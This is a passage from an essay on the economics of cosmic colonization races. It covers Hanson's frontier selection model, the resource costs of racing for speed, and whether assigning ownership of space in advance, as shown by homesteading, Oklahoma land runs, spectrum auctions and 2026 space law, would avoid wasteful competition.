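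Far from its origin, the wave of settlement may take on a steady shape that moves outward at a constant speed. A colony's value to someone who wants descendants at the front then depends only on its position relative to the wave. At a wave speed of 0.451c, a colony at the front today is worth as much as a colony at the front in a thousand years, 451 light-years further out. Hanson concluded that the colonists would have infinite patience about investments whose returns keep pace with the wave. They would give up one seed at the front now for slightly more than one seed at the front in a million years. He suggested that this might affect how they treat research, although his model has no new technology to discover.

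The same colonists care very little about anything that stays in one place. In the example, a seed that lands ten years late is 4.5 light-years behind the front. Seeds fly faster than the wave, so its offspring could catch up by flying about 46 light-years further than usual. Only about 1% of those that would otherwise have arrived would survive the extra distance. Landing ten years late therefore destroys about 99% of the seed's value, a compound loss of about 37% per year.

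This is why the colonists neglect what they leave behind. A patient landowner on Earth has a reason to protect a forest that will supply clean water in a century, but a frontier colonist gains almost nothing from keeping an oasis productive that long, because the front will be 45 light-years away by then.

### What the fire leaves

Accidents and small delays eventually cause most lineages to fall behind the front, where most of the settled volume will lie and many oases are already occupied. Hanson calculated that each generation there waits longer before launching, tries a wider range of oases and puts more resources into finding out which are free. If seed toughness is fixed, each generation also sends out more seeds at lower speeds.

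But these colonists still want to catch up, so they leave an oasis empty if it would grow too slowly. When a launch slows an oasis's growth, anyone who remains is in a hurry to leave too. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling, leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched and occasionally misses a sapling.

The colonization wave uses up whatever helps a seed grow quickly into a colony that can launch more seeds. In the mailing-list post *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) gave the example of seeds that grow faster in comets than in asteroids. The wave would then leave behind systems with plenty of asteroids but few comets. Stars and large planets might survive almost intact, so "burning the commons" need not mean using up most of its matter.

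The worked example cannot describe the regions behind the front, because it assumes a constant rate of loss per light-year. At a constant rate, risk-neutral colonists, who care only about average results, would always do better to keep a seed flying than to land it somewhere crowded, so no seed would ever land. Hanson's account of these regions relies on a rate of loss that rises with the distance flown.

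### Life at the edge

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described how such settlers might live a million years from now. Their seeds might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship, and might carry a single mind or the information to build trillions. A colony would be an industrial economy of mines, factories, power lines and launchers. It would spend little on luxuries, because colonies that spent more would have fallen behind long before.

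Hanson expected life on the frontier to be about as hard as it is for most wild animals, or as it was for most people in history, though the colonists could still find value and happiness in it. They might rank each other by how close they were to the leading edge, and build group identities around differences in strategy that we would hardly notice. Those who had fallen behind would prefer a gamble between going much faster and much slower to a reliable middle speed, since only luck could return them to the front.

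Even so, an intense race could favour some cooperation. Colonists with a common ancestor might form what Hanson calls a thread, a long strip of settled space ending at the front. Its members would keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Threads that did this well would gradually widen their section of the front.

Hanson also revised his picture of the regions behind the frontier. Colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources to settling down. If a few of them stayed at only a few oases, their descendants could soon refill the surrounding area. He assumed that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than seizing it, so the first to stay could keep out later arrivals. The interior would then be full of life instead of burnt out, and its character would depend on whatever had made those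 few colonists stay, which he considered somewhat arbitrary.

This revision matters a great deal for the argument against a market order because strict selection for speed applies only near the moving edge, and most of settled space eventually lies behind it. The people who fill the interior would descend from racers, and the best resources there might be gone. But they would not have to keep racing, and they could value music or friendship if those values had survived the journey or arisen again.

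How extreme the racers become also depends on how much their values vary. If every seed copied its parent's values exactly, selection could favour only the most expansionist of the original settlers, who might not be very extreme. If values changed often, far more ruthless racers could appear, but so could colonists who wanted to settle down.

Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants. That is a confident estimate for the year one million, but it falls far short of predicting that the frontier will burn. He said he was neither praising this future nor warning against it. He also accepted that strong coordination could prevent it, if it began before the fastest colonists were out of reach.

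### Selection at a moving edge on Earth

Biologists have tested the central mechanism on beetles. In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) let bean beetles spread along rows of connected dishes for ten generations. In nine populations, the beetles bred in whichever dish they had reached. In nine others, the experimenters shuffled the beetles among the occupied dishes every generation, so good travellers could not pass on their position at the front.

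The unshuffled populations spread 8.9% further on average, and their descendants had evolved to travel further. But the variance in speed between these populations was 41 times as great, and the two slowest populations were unshuffled. Often only one or two beetles founded each new colony at the front, so chance strongly influenced which genes spread.

Software might follow Hanson's model more closely than beetles do, because an AI that copies itself exactly is more like a plant that reproduces asexually. Ochocki and Miller mention an experiment with such plants, in which evolution made the invasions more alike. They suggest that when offspring are copies of a single parent, the fastest lineage takes over the front.

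*Living on the Edge* (Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, 2026) reports that cane toads at the front of their invasion of Australia are more mobile than those in areas settled earlier. But it also describes some fronts that break into patches and others that stall even though the habitat ahead looks suitable. Selection can also change direction after the front has passed. Garlic mustard at the edge of its range invests heavily in chemicals that suppress native competitors, while populations further back quickly evolve to invest less.

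### The silent sky

Hanson wrote the 1998 paper to improve the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, not to address AI or economic policy. He thought the search relied too much on astronomers' intuitions about how societies behave. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, had argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves, so any that last long enough to settle the galaxy will be peaceful and in no hurry to expand.

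Hanson was trying to explain why the universe looks unused. A survey of 230 nearby stars similar to the Sun found that surrounding matter was blocking less than 1% of each star's light and re-emitting it as heat, so nobody there seems to be collecting much of it. Hanson proposed that a wave of settlement could have passed through long ago, taken what it needed for rapid growth and moved on. We would then be one of the saplings growing up behind it. The idea can in principle be tested by looking for the wall of activity that should exist somewhere in the distance. When he announced the paper, Hanson added that there should also be large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds.

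Readers objected that life fills every available niche, so somebody would have stayed behind or followed. Hanson (2000) replied in another post, *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, that this was probably true eventually but might take a long time. Variation would first have to produce colonists who race, and then descendants who stop. He expected most settlers to come from slower waves with the same origin as the first. In the original paper, he had calculated that a second wave at less than 79% of the first one's speed would have covered less than half its volume, because 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. This answers the objection only if we happen to live in the gap between a fast wave and a slower one.

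His later work explains the silence differently. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, keep the cycle of landing, growing and flying on, but they assume that expanding civilizations hold the space they take and visibly change it. Since we see no such regions, none has reached us yet. We probably can't see them coming because they expand at more than half the speed of light, which leaves little time between first sight and arrival. On these estimates, we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. A race at the frontier is compatible with either explanation, so rejecting the burnt-out galaxy doesn't rule out the race.

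### What the model leaves out

Hanson's model leaves out property rights, its most important omission for the question of a market order. Wei Dai asked in 1998 how the results would change if colonists could enforce ownership of the oases ahead. He thought perfect rights would make things simple, since the colonists could divide up space before leaving home and each could then settle its share at whatever pace it liked. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, answered that he had not modelled this case. Selection alone predicts what colonists will do when there are no property rights, but once there are, their behaviour depends on what the owners want, which he did not know how to predict.

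Hanson had reasons to doubt that anyone could enforce property rights on the frontier, mainly that a settler who has already slipped ahead would be hard to catch. But his model assumes the absence of ownership rather than deriving it. The paper shows what would happen on a frontier where resources go to whoever arrives first, and leaves open whether the frontier has to work that way.

Hanson also acknowledged that he had not properly modelled slower waves, coordination between colonies, attitudes to risk, uneven space or changes in colonists' preferences behind the front. He said the earliest stage of settlement, when technology is still improving, needed separate treatment.

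He also never put realistic numbers on the three quantities that matter most: how fast a colony grows, how many resources a seed requires at each speed, and how many seeds are lost per light-year. In 2000 he still said he needed better estimates. Without them, the model gives the direction of selection but not how much of the commons would burn.

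## How much of the cosmos a race would consume

Hanson's model is equally compatible with a race that burns a millionth of the resources and one that burns nearly all of them. The fraction matters to the case against a market order because few people would accept a world authority to save a millionth of the resources.

### A tiny handicap in a finite race

In one thought experiment, two neighbouring civilizations start settling an empty universe at about the same time. The Locusts only want to expand, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich and happy lives. The Eudaimonians copy the Locusts' strategy until they have claimed the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then start building.

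Their one handicap is that their probes must carry instructions about what to do afterwards. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI, star maps, engines, shielding and the plans for a whole industry, so a few extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the Locusts would be ahead by a hundredth of a light-year (less than four light-days), which would matter less than chance differences in the spacing of stars.

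If probes could keep reaching new galaxies forever, even this handicap would eventually decide the race, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies away too quickly for anything launched from here to catch them. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that we can still affect a region 16.5 billion light-years in radius, containing about 20 billion galaxies. If the two civilizations started ten light-years apart, the Locusts would need to travel about 10 trillion light-years to make up that distance, which is about 600 times the radius of that region.

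Hanson accepted much of this argument. He agreed that a group with a large part of the early frontier could end up with a large part of the unburned resources, provided it raced as hard as its rivals and used each oasis only once the front had moved well beyond it. But he thought this would take much foresight and self-control. Designers can program self-control into a probe, and error correction can preserve it as the probe copies itself, but the designers have to program it before launch.

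The argument is also more informative about who would win than about how much the winners would burn. If the Locusts gain ground by burning whole star systems, the Eudaimonians also have to burn them to keep up. The Eudaimonians would stop once burning no longer gained them anything, and they would certainly not burn the last galaxies, since there would be nowhere left to race to.

### Few flights, little selection

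Hanson's seeds cross space in short hops, so selection acts on them over many generations. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) instead proposes flying directly to every reachable galaxy. Intergalactic space is so empty that going farther mostly just takes longer. In this plan, machines take about 31 years to dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm then powers launchers that send out probes, each with a 30-gram replicator and enough fuel to stop. When a replicator arrives, it builds another swarm and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy.

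| Launch speed | Braking engine | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 0.8c | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 0.99c | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The fastest launch takes less energy than the fusion one because an antimatter probe weighs 5 kilograms instead of 15 tonnes. (The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies.) With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would need roughly 900 to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still very little compared with its output over billions of years.

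Two or three generations of probes would reach nearly every star. The seeds in the earlier worked example flew 139 light-years per generation, so they would need about 720 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. A type that multiplied 1% faster per generation would gain almost 1,300-fold on its rivals over that many generations, but only 3% over three. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that settlers would not evolve a tendency to waste resources, and that their founders could control the project more easily. But founders who already want to race can choose to burn resources without any evolution.

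The plan is most sensitive to its assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency. At 0.99c, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit an unshielded probe as hard as a grenade. Under the plan's estimate of the dust, about 31 probes would have to leave for one to reach the furthest galaxies. That number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to 31 to the tenth power, or more than 700 trillion. The launch would then need the sun's entire output for about five billion years instead of 2.3 hours. Settlers would probably have to make shorter flights or build better shields, and shorter flights would bring back Hanson's many generations of settlement.

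### What speed costs

The 2013 plan was not designed for speed. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asked what would happen if it were. Suppose a group sets aside a mass R for a launch. It makes a share f of this mass into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to propel them. A mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Setting the probes' kinetic energy equal to the energy available gives

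(γ − 1) · f · R · c² = (1 − f) · R · c²

R and c² cancel, which leaves γ = 1/f, and therefore

v = c · √(1 − f²)

| Share of mass in probes (f) | Mass burned per kg of probe | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.54 kg | 0.76c |
| 0.27 | 2.7 kg | 0.96c |
| 0.10 | 9 kg | 0.995c |
| 0.01 | 99 kg | 0.99995c |

Ord notes that the reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so a civilization limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling close to light speed. But slow probes need very little energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* puts the energy for a small probe at 0.1c at around 10^15 joules, less than a civilization using all the sunlight that reaches its planet would collect in a second. Near light speed, extra energy adds much less reach. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes 3.5 times the energy and adds less than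 3% to the reachable volume.

Reaching 0.96c burns 73% of the launch mass, but the launch mass can be a tiny part of what the settlers will own. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could send more than five million kilograms of probes at this speed to each of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe.

Materials also limit how fast a racer can go. Interstellar gas hits a fast probe like a proton beam, and at about 0.997c it would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron. A long, thin probe could go faster, and heavier shields help against dust, so a determined racer could keep putting more resources into speed for a while. But the volume that settlers can harvest for fuel grows with the cube of its radius. Even a Lorentz factor (γ) of 100 million would require a harvesting radius only 464 times that needed for a γ of 2, and a single solar system can supply enough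 fuel for a γ of 2. Sandberg therefore concludes that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with the space within reach.

### Rivals who start together

Sandberg then considers two groups that launch from the same place and can't take resources the other has already claimed. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins everything by sending equally heavy probes to the same places and using its extra resources to make them faster. If the poorer group concentrated on a few targets, the richer one would see this and do the same. The poorer group's best hope is surprise, so it has a reason to launch early and in secret.

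Otherwise, waiting is often sensible. A ship that leaves d years later at speed v₂ overtakes one travelling at v₁ over a distance L if

L · (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Over a billion light-years, travelling about one part in a billion faster makes up for leaving a year later. For a civilization without rivals, Ord's estimates support Christiano's point that delay wastes little. Ord estimates that about three galaxies move out of reach each year, or one part in 5 billion of the total, so a delay of 10 million years would lose about 0.2%. Rival groups might all wait until their technology stopped improving, but the poorer ones would then expect to lose.

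A group can sometimes reach a distant target sooner by gathering fuel nearby first. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a target 200 light-years away at 0.83c, arriving after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 0.55c, so a direct trip would take it 361 years. If it first settles nearby systems and pools their resources, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it has to gather for at least 7 years but no more than 40.

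This assumes that settlers can use a new system's resources immediately. If it took them 40 years, the poorer group would arrive after about 254 years and lose. Over millions of light-years, that delay would hardly matter. The richer group could also gather fuel first, and would then win again.

Once both groups are travelling as fast as their materials allow, extra resources cannot get them there earlier, but each group can still use them to build more probes. Each extra probe is another chance to win, because it might happen to arrive first or the rival's probe might break down. Sandberg identifies this as one of two cases in which it would be rational to devote enormous resources to probes. The other is a route so dangerous that almost no probes survive.

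### How most of it could still burn

The low estimates assume long direct flights, a top speed that takes few resources to reach, and little benefit from using more resources beyond that. The high estimates assume that at least one of these is false.

Competition to arrive first could push racers to ever higher speeds, but heat and dust would probably stop this escalation long before it used up a galaxy. The energy that such speeds require is sometimes given as a reason to expect a ruinous race. If one side launches at 0.99c, the other must launch at 0.999c to get there first, and each additional nine multiplies the energy by about 3.2. Over a million light-years, the first extra nine brings a probe in about 9,000 years earlier and the next only about 900, but even a year's lead could be enough to claim a galaxy, so racers might keep using more energy for very small gains.

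Escalation without such a limit would be much worse. Suppose two players each own half a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy by burning some of what they have. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the burning. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

0.5 − a + a / (a + b)

A gains by burning more until b / (a + b)² falls to 1. With equal players, each burns 0.25, or half of what it owned. Each finishes with three-quarters of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had split the prize peacefully. If 100 players owned the first galaxy in equal parts, they would burn 99% of it, so competition would use up almost the full value of the prize, as with the boats on the open lake.

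The loss also depends on the size of the prize relative to what the players can burn. If the same two players were competing for 1,000 galaxies, they would burn their entire home galaxy, but this would be only 0.1% of the total. A race that starts from one solar system and aims at 20 billion galaxies therefore can't waste much at first. The danger would come later, if players who had settled galaxies competed for others of similar size and extra probes or warships kept winning more territory.

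*[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* describes another way a race could burn a great deal of matter, using probes that gather it and copy themselves without stopping. The probes may carry whole societies that keep improving their engines. A swarm of them could sweep through an entire galaxy at once, while an ordinary probe would need about 50,000 years to spread across one. Because competition would continue throughout the flight, even a direct route could involve many generations. To bring some of the matter they collect up to their own speed, the probes must throw the rest backwards, which makes it harder for anyone behind them to use. According to the essay, a large part of the reachable resources, perhaps most, would end up as rocket exhaust.

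Commenters replied that collecting matter at such speeds takes a huge amount of energy. They also pointed out that a probe flying straight at 0.99c could beat one flying at 0.999c with detours for fuel. The faster speed shortens the trip by less than 1%, so a detour of 1% would cancel the gain. The essay's author answered that probes would then compete to make as few stops as possible.

Technology also limits how much matter racers can burn. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight over their lives. Racers powered only by starlight could use up less than a thousandth of the stars' mass as fuel, however fiercely they competed. Dropping matter into a black hole releases 5.7% of the matter's mass as light. Sandberg assumes perfect conversion of mass into energy, which would let probes travel fast on little fuel but would also let a reckless civilization burn a whole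 galaxy.

A race for speed alone would probably consume only a small fraction of the reachable universe, because going faster soon gains little extra territory. Large losses are more plausible from a race to send more probes or from an arms race, but nobody has realistically estimated how much either would consume.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Burning even a small amount of resources could be a large loss if they would be far more useful later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that energy could support about 10^30 times as much computation in the distant future. Computers must erase information to correct errors. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least k · T · ln 2 of energy, where k is a constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. The radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees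 above absolute zero and will cool to around 10^−30 degrees in about 1.4 trillion years, so each joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth could eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

They acknowledge that practical machines would fall far short of a gain of 10^30. Below about 10^−8 degrees, quantum effects become the main cause of memory errors, and at that temperature the gain would be about 270 million. Near the final temperature, even a computer the size of a supercluster would need about 100 quadrillion years to cool down after erasing a single bit.

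In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object to the reasoning behind the 10^30 figure, which assumes that a computer has to release its disorder into the background radiation. The universe is full of things at different temperatures, such as hot stars and cold dust, and these can absorb disorder until their temperatures even out. A computer uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's disorder and the most disorder it could have. One bit of negentropy corrects one bit of error at any temperature. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson explains that a civilization therefore loses nothing by using its negentropy now. Waiting would help only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up the useful differences within that matter.

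This criticism undermines the case for waiting, but it doesn't make burning harmless. Bennett and colleagues assume a careful civilization that keeps its waste heat in matter it controls. A racer that lets the heat escape into space gives up some of the later benefit. They also find that even spent, inert matter is worth owning, because it can hold disorder until the universe is colder. If they are right, settlers have another reason to claim as much territory as they can.

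Sandberg relied on the 10^30 figure in his warning about settlement. His calculations did not support the view that settling space would itself waste significant resources, but he denied that it was "so innocuous that it can be allowed to happen in any form". Nobody can enforce an agreement across vast distances. If settlers lose contact with one another before adopting any ground rules, or after adopting bad ones, he thinks they could waste a great deal through conflict or by using resources too early. The size of this loss is uncertain because the figure is disputed, but conflict could cause large losses even if the figure is wrong.

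Distance limits how much the founders could correct later. Ord calculates that only about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies we can affect are close enough for a ship to reach them and a signal to return. The founders would never learn whether settlers in the other nine-tenths had kept to the rules.

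## Whether assigning ownership of space in advance ends the race

Hanson's frontier follows first possession, the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever reaches or occupies it first. The rule creates owners, which the crowded lake lacked. But people who know that a thing will be owned will compete to become its owner, and the competition can use up everything the owner would have gained.

Yoram Barzel showed in *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968) that if the first firm to introduce a new product keeps the market, rivals will introduce it before it is worth introducing. David Haddock extended the argument to first possession in general in *First Possession versus Optimal Timing* (1986).

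Suppose a farm on a remote plot costs $1,000 to set up. The income it could earn grows 3% a year as towns and railways come closer, and the interest rate is 5%. Waiting a year saves $50 in interest, so a secure owner waits until the farm would earn $50 a year. If the plot belongs to the first arrival, someone will settle as soon as the future income is worth $1,000, which at these rates happens when the farm earns only $20 a year. The settler arrives about 30 years early and makes no profit. On that date, a secure owner's right to wait would have been worth $326.

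Rivals can also waste resources by spending on speed. In the standard contest model, as in the earlier contest for a second galaxy, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one rival spends x, and the others spend S in total. That rival gains by spending more until 100 · S / (x + S)² falls to 1. With ten equal rivals, this happens when each spends 9, for a total of 90. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth 10, so each ends up only 1 better off on average.

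### When one rival is far ahead

The loss shrinks when the rivals are unequal. Dean Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, made this part of the case for the rule. The settler with the lowest costs only has to arrive just before the second-best would, and keeps the difference. In the farm example, let everyone else's cost stay at $1,000:

| Cost for the best-placed settler | Profit under first possession | Profit if free to wait | Share kept |
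|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | $326 | 0% |
| $800 | $200 | $378 | 53% |
| $500 | $500 | $517 | 97% |
| $400 | $600 | $600 | 100% |

A settler who needs only $400 would have come at that date anyway, so the race changes nothing.

When luck matters more, weaker rivals keep competing, so one contestant's advantage reduces total spending less. If one of the ten contestants can buy speed at half the price the others pay, total spending falls only from 90 to about 70. At a tenth of the price, it falls to about 19.

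Under first possession, the race wastes the most when the competitors are nearly equal, as groups would be if they launched from the same solar system with similar AIs and the same knowledge of physics. A group with a long lead would waste much less, but it would also take nearly all of space and could become the singleton that a market order is supposed to do without.

### What a prior division changes

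Assigning ownership before anyone sets out removes the reason to hurry, because the owner of the remote plot can wait until it earns $50 a year.

In an auction, ten equal rivals would each bid close to 100, so the winner would pay more than all ten racers spent together. But the seller would still have the money and could give 10 to each rival. If the prize is divisible, splitting it equally gives the same result without an auction. A lottery would give each rival a one-in-ten chance of the whole prize. Under any of these arrangements, each rival's expected gain is 10, compared with 1 in the race.

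When rivals differ, an auction has the further advantage of giving the space to the highest bidder, who is often the one able to do the most with it. But an auction needs a seller whose ownership the bidders accept, and nobody owns distant regions of space such as the Andromeda galaxy.

Assigning ownership in advance does not end the race if spending can influence the division. If the ten rivals hire lobbyists instead of building probes, and each one's share depends on its spending as its chance of winning did before, the formula still gives spending of 9 each and 90 in all. The waste falls only if the division depends weakly on spending. For example, if doubling its spending raises a rival's share relative to another's by 7% instead of doubling it, each rival spends 0.9 and the total waste is 9.

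If the competitors are countries, some of this effort could be military. In *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, Francois and Polanco (2026) try to explain why governments pay for research that could help their firms seize resources in space, even though international law makes the governments liable for the damage. They argue that firms with more capacity for conflict help a government push for a better treaty. The treaty may prevent fighting, but only after each side has paid to prepare for it.

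A similar worry appears in the supplement on dividing space to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. According to the critical essay *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the supplement warns that people who expect space to be divided by bargaining power will spend the period of fastest AI progress trying to strengthen their position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Dividing space based on facts that nobody can change anymore, such as a past census, would leave less to fight about, though the rivals could still fight over which facts to use.

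### Land and radio licences

American land policy is the best-known test of these ideas. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could have 160 acres for a small fee if they lived on the land and farmed it for five years. About 1.6 million claims succeeded, covering about 270 million acres, around a tenth of the country. Estimates of the share of claimants who completed the five years range from about 40% to somewhat over half. In *The Race for Property Rights*, Terry Anderson and Peter Hill (1990) argued that the land was not really free, because settlers came before farming was profitable, as in the example of the remote plot, and used up much of the land's value in hard early years.

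Douglas Allen argued in *Homesteading and Property Rights* (1991) that the rush to homestead served a purpose. Native nations lived on the land, and the United States wanted to hold it against them and other claimants. Filling it quickly with settlers cost less than sending soldiers. If he is right, part of what looks like waste was a burden of conquest, borne mostly by the people who lost the land. His argument also suggests that a government would refuse to wait its turn in space if it doubted that others would respect its share, because a rush of settlers would help defend that share.

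Within 17 years, the federal government allocated land in Oklahoma by race, lottery and auction. About 50,000 people raced for some 12,000 plots in April 1889. Some winners had entered early, and the courts spent years on disputes over their claims. In 1893 more than 100,000 people raced for about 40,000 plots in the Cherokee Outlet. For its next large opening, in 1901, the government held a lottery, and about 165,000 people registered for 13,000 plots. In 1906 it sold the Big Pasture, a former grazing reserve, by sealed bids.

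These figures count the losers but not what they spent, so we can't use them to work out how much of the land's value the runs destroyed. The lottery drew almost 13 people for each plot, compared with about four in the first run. Entrants didn't have to race, but they did have to register in person, and many travelled a long way for a poor chance of winning. When anyone can enter a lottery, people keep joining until the chance of winning is worth only about as much as the money and effort of entering. A lottery therefore saves resources only if the list of entrants is closed or entering takes almost no money or effort.

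The same thing happened with radio spectrum in the 1980s, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave away mobile phone licences by lottery. Thomas Hazlett and Robert Michaels (1993) studied the lotteries in *The Cost of Rent-Seeking*. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for 643 licences, or more than 600 for each. Companies sold ready-made applications to people who had no plans to run a telephone network. One group of winners sold its licence for Cape Cod to Southwestern Bell for $41 million.

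The FCC began auctioning licences in 1994, and the first ten, for nationwide paging, raised $617 million. It reported to Congress in 1997 that issuing a licence had taken an average of 720 days with hearings, 412 with lotteries and 233 with auctions. This is fairly strong evidence that an auction replaces wasteful effort with a payment.

Assigning rights to the radio spectrum did not end the fights over it. In 1996 Congress reserved the new digital television channels for existing stations, which did not have to bid. That year a company called NextWave bid $4.7 billion for mobile licences, to be paid in instalments. It then went bankrupt, and litigation over the licences lasted until 2003. Bidders for galaxies would also have to pay largely with promises of future payment, since nobody today owns anything of comparable value.

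### The law in 2026

Outer space, including the Moon, is "not subject to national appropriation" under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. *Return to the Moon* (Nelson and Schuman, 2026) argues that the treaty still favours whoever builds first. A state keeps jurisdiction over its stations, can require notice from visitors, and can expect others not to interfere harmfully. A base on the best ice deposit could therefore keep rivals away without claiming the ground beneath it. In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, said he wanted to reach the best part of the Moon first and "claim that for America". NASA was planning to put a nuclear reactor there by 2030.

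The rules on extracted material are more disputed. The United States in 2015 and Luxembourg in 2017 granted property rights in resources that companies collect in space, according to EJIL Blog's *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law?* The United Arab Emirates and Japan also have space mining laws, according to The Space Review. ESIL's *Space Mining in Practice* reports that states and experts still disagree about whether such mining is legal under international law.

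These national laws resemble the rules of the open lake, where nobody owned the water but each boat owned its catch. Under such rules, miners own only the ore they have dug, so they have a reason to dig too fast. Lueck distinguished these rules from ones that give the whole resource to whoever claims it first. Miners who can claim a whole deposit have a reason to arrive too early, but afterwards they have a reason to look after it.

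The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space rather than a treaty, hold that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. Eight countries signed them in 2020, and Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The Space Review notes that China and Russia have declined to sign and are building their own lunar framework.

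The main legal development of 2026 is a consolidated draft of principles on space resources, which a United Nations working group published in September (Ünüvar, 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*). The principles will not be binding, and member states are still negotiating them ahead of a session in April 2027. *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (Space Renaissance International, 2025) shows that a clause stating that extraction does not inherently amount to appropriation was still not agreed in October 2025. None of these instruments allocates a star system to anyone.

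### Proposals to divide space before anyone reaches it

Some proposals would give legal ownership to whoever takes possession first. CEI's *Homesteading the Final Frontier* argues that the lack of clear property rights holds back investment in space, and proposes that American law recognise claims there. That might well attract investors to the Moon. Over longer distances, it would give rivals the same reason to hurry that the Oklahoma settlers had.

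William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, listed space governance among the grand challenges of rapid AI progress in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). MacAskill gives specific proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. He thinks space is reasonably likely to be divided by what he calls "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab a resource holds it indefinitely, and that this could waste almost all of space's potential value.

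He would first try to delay the grab for space resources. Countries could ban some uses of these resources, require international approval for others, or agree on limits that apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A new law could also require international agreement for any claim outside the solar system. He suspects such a clause would meet little resistance, because few officials expect it to matter.

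80,000 Hours' *Space governance* gives a reason for similar optimism. Any one country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive into the distant future, so governments should care little about who gets remote resources and may use their votes to signal goodwill. But if governments make a promise because they care little about the resources, they may abandon it just as easily later. MacAskill expects leaders to realise that settlement is coming perhaps only a few years before it happens, and by then they would care a great deal about who gets the resources.

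Dividing the distant galaxies would also not end the race for the Sun's energy. MacAskill points out that a country or company that captured much of the Sun's output could outgrow all the others without using force. The winner could then ignore any division of the galaxies it disliked, so an agreement about deep space probably has to cover the solar system too.

Rules can limit racing without assigning ownership of all of space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) suggests that every probe leaving the solar system should carry an AI to enforce a common code, including any rules against burning resources for speed. It also discusses delaying departure until people have had time to choose the code carefully. The delay would only require controlling launches from one solar system, though the code might not hold after the probes leave.

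### Who counts as a claimant

Dividing Ord's 20 billion affectable galaxies equally among the about 8 billion people alive today would give each person two and a half. MacAskill doubts that equal division is such an easy answer, and asks about future generations, digital people and people who don't want to own a distant star.

If new people qualify for shares, people can gain by copying themselves, as they could under a guaranteed income. If ten people are due to divide a prize equally and one of them first makes 90 copies of herself, she and her copies hold 91% of the claims. A commenter on the essay about *AI 2040* raised this problem, and the essay's author suggested treating all copies of a person as one claimant. This would work for exact copies but not for fast-growing families of AIs that merely share their founder's values. A closed list of claimants avoids the problem altogether,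 though it gives nothing to anyone created later.

One compromise is to hold back most of the territory. The *AI 2040* supplement considers distributing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes instead to allocate everything within 1,000 light-years first and each further 1,000-light-year shell later. The next two shells have seven and 19 times the volume of the first region, so the first round would give away very little of the total.

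Holding back some territory for later rounds of allocation leaves room for people not yet born and for corrections. But later rounds give everyone something new to compete for, and those who did well in the first round would have more to spend on the second. The territory held back also needs protection from settlers who decide not to wait.

### Dividing what nobody has seen

Nobody knows which galaxies will be most useful, and dividing land without understanding it can go wrong. Under the Homestead Act, officials gave out plots of 160 acres, which suited the wetter east but were too small for much of the dry Great Plains. Zeynep Hansen and Gary Libecap (2004), in *Small Farms, Externalities, and the Dust Bowl of the 1930s*, found that small farms there worked more of their land intensively and did less to prevent erosion, partly because much of the benefit would have gone to their neighbours.

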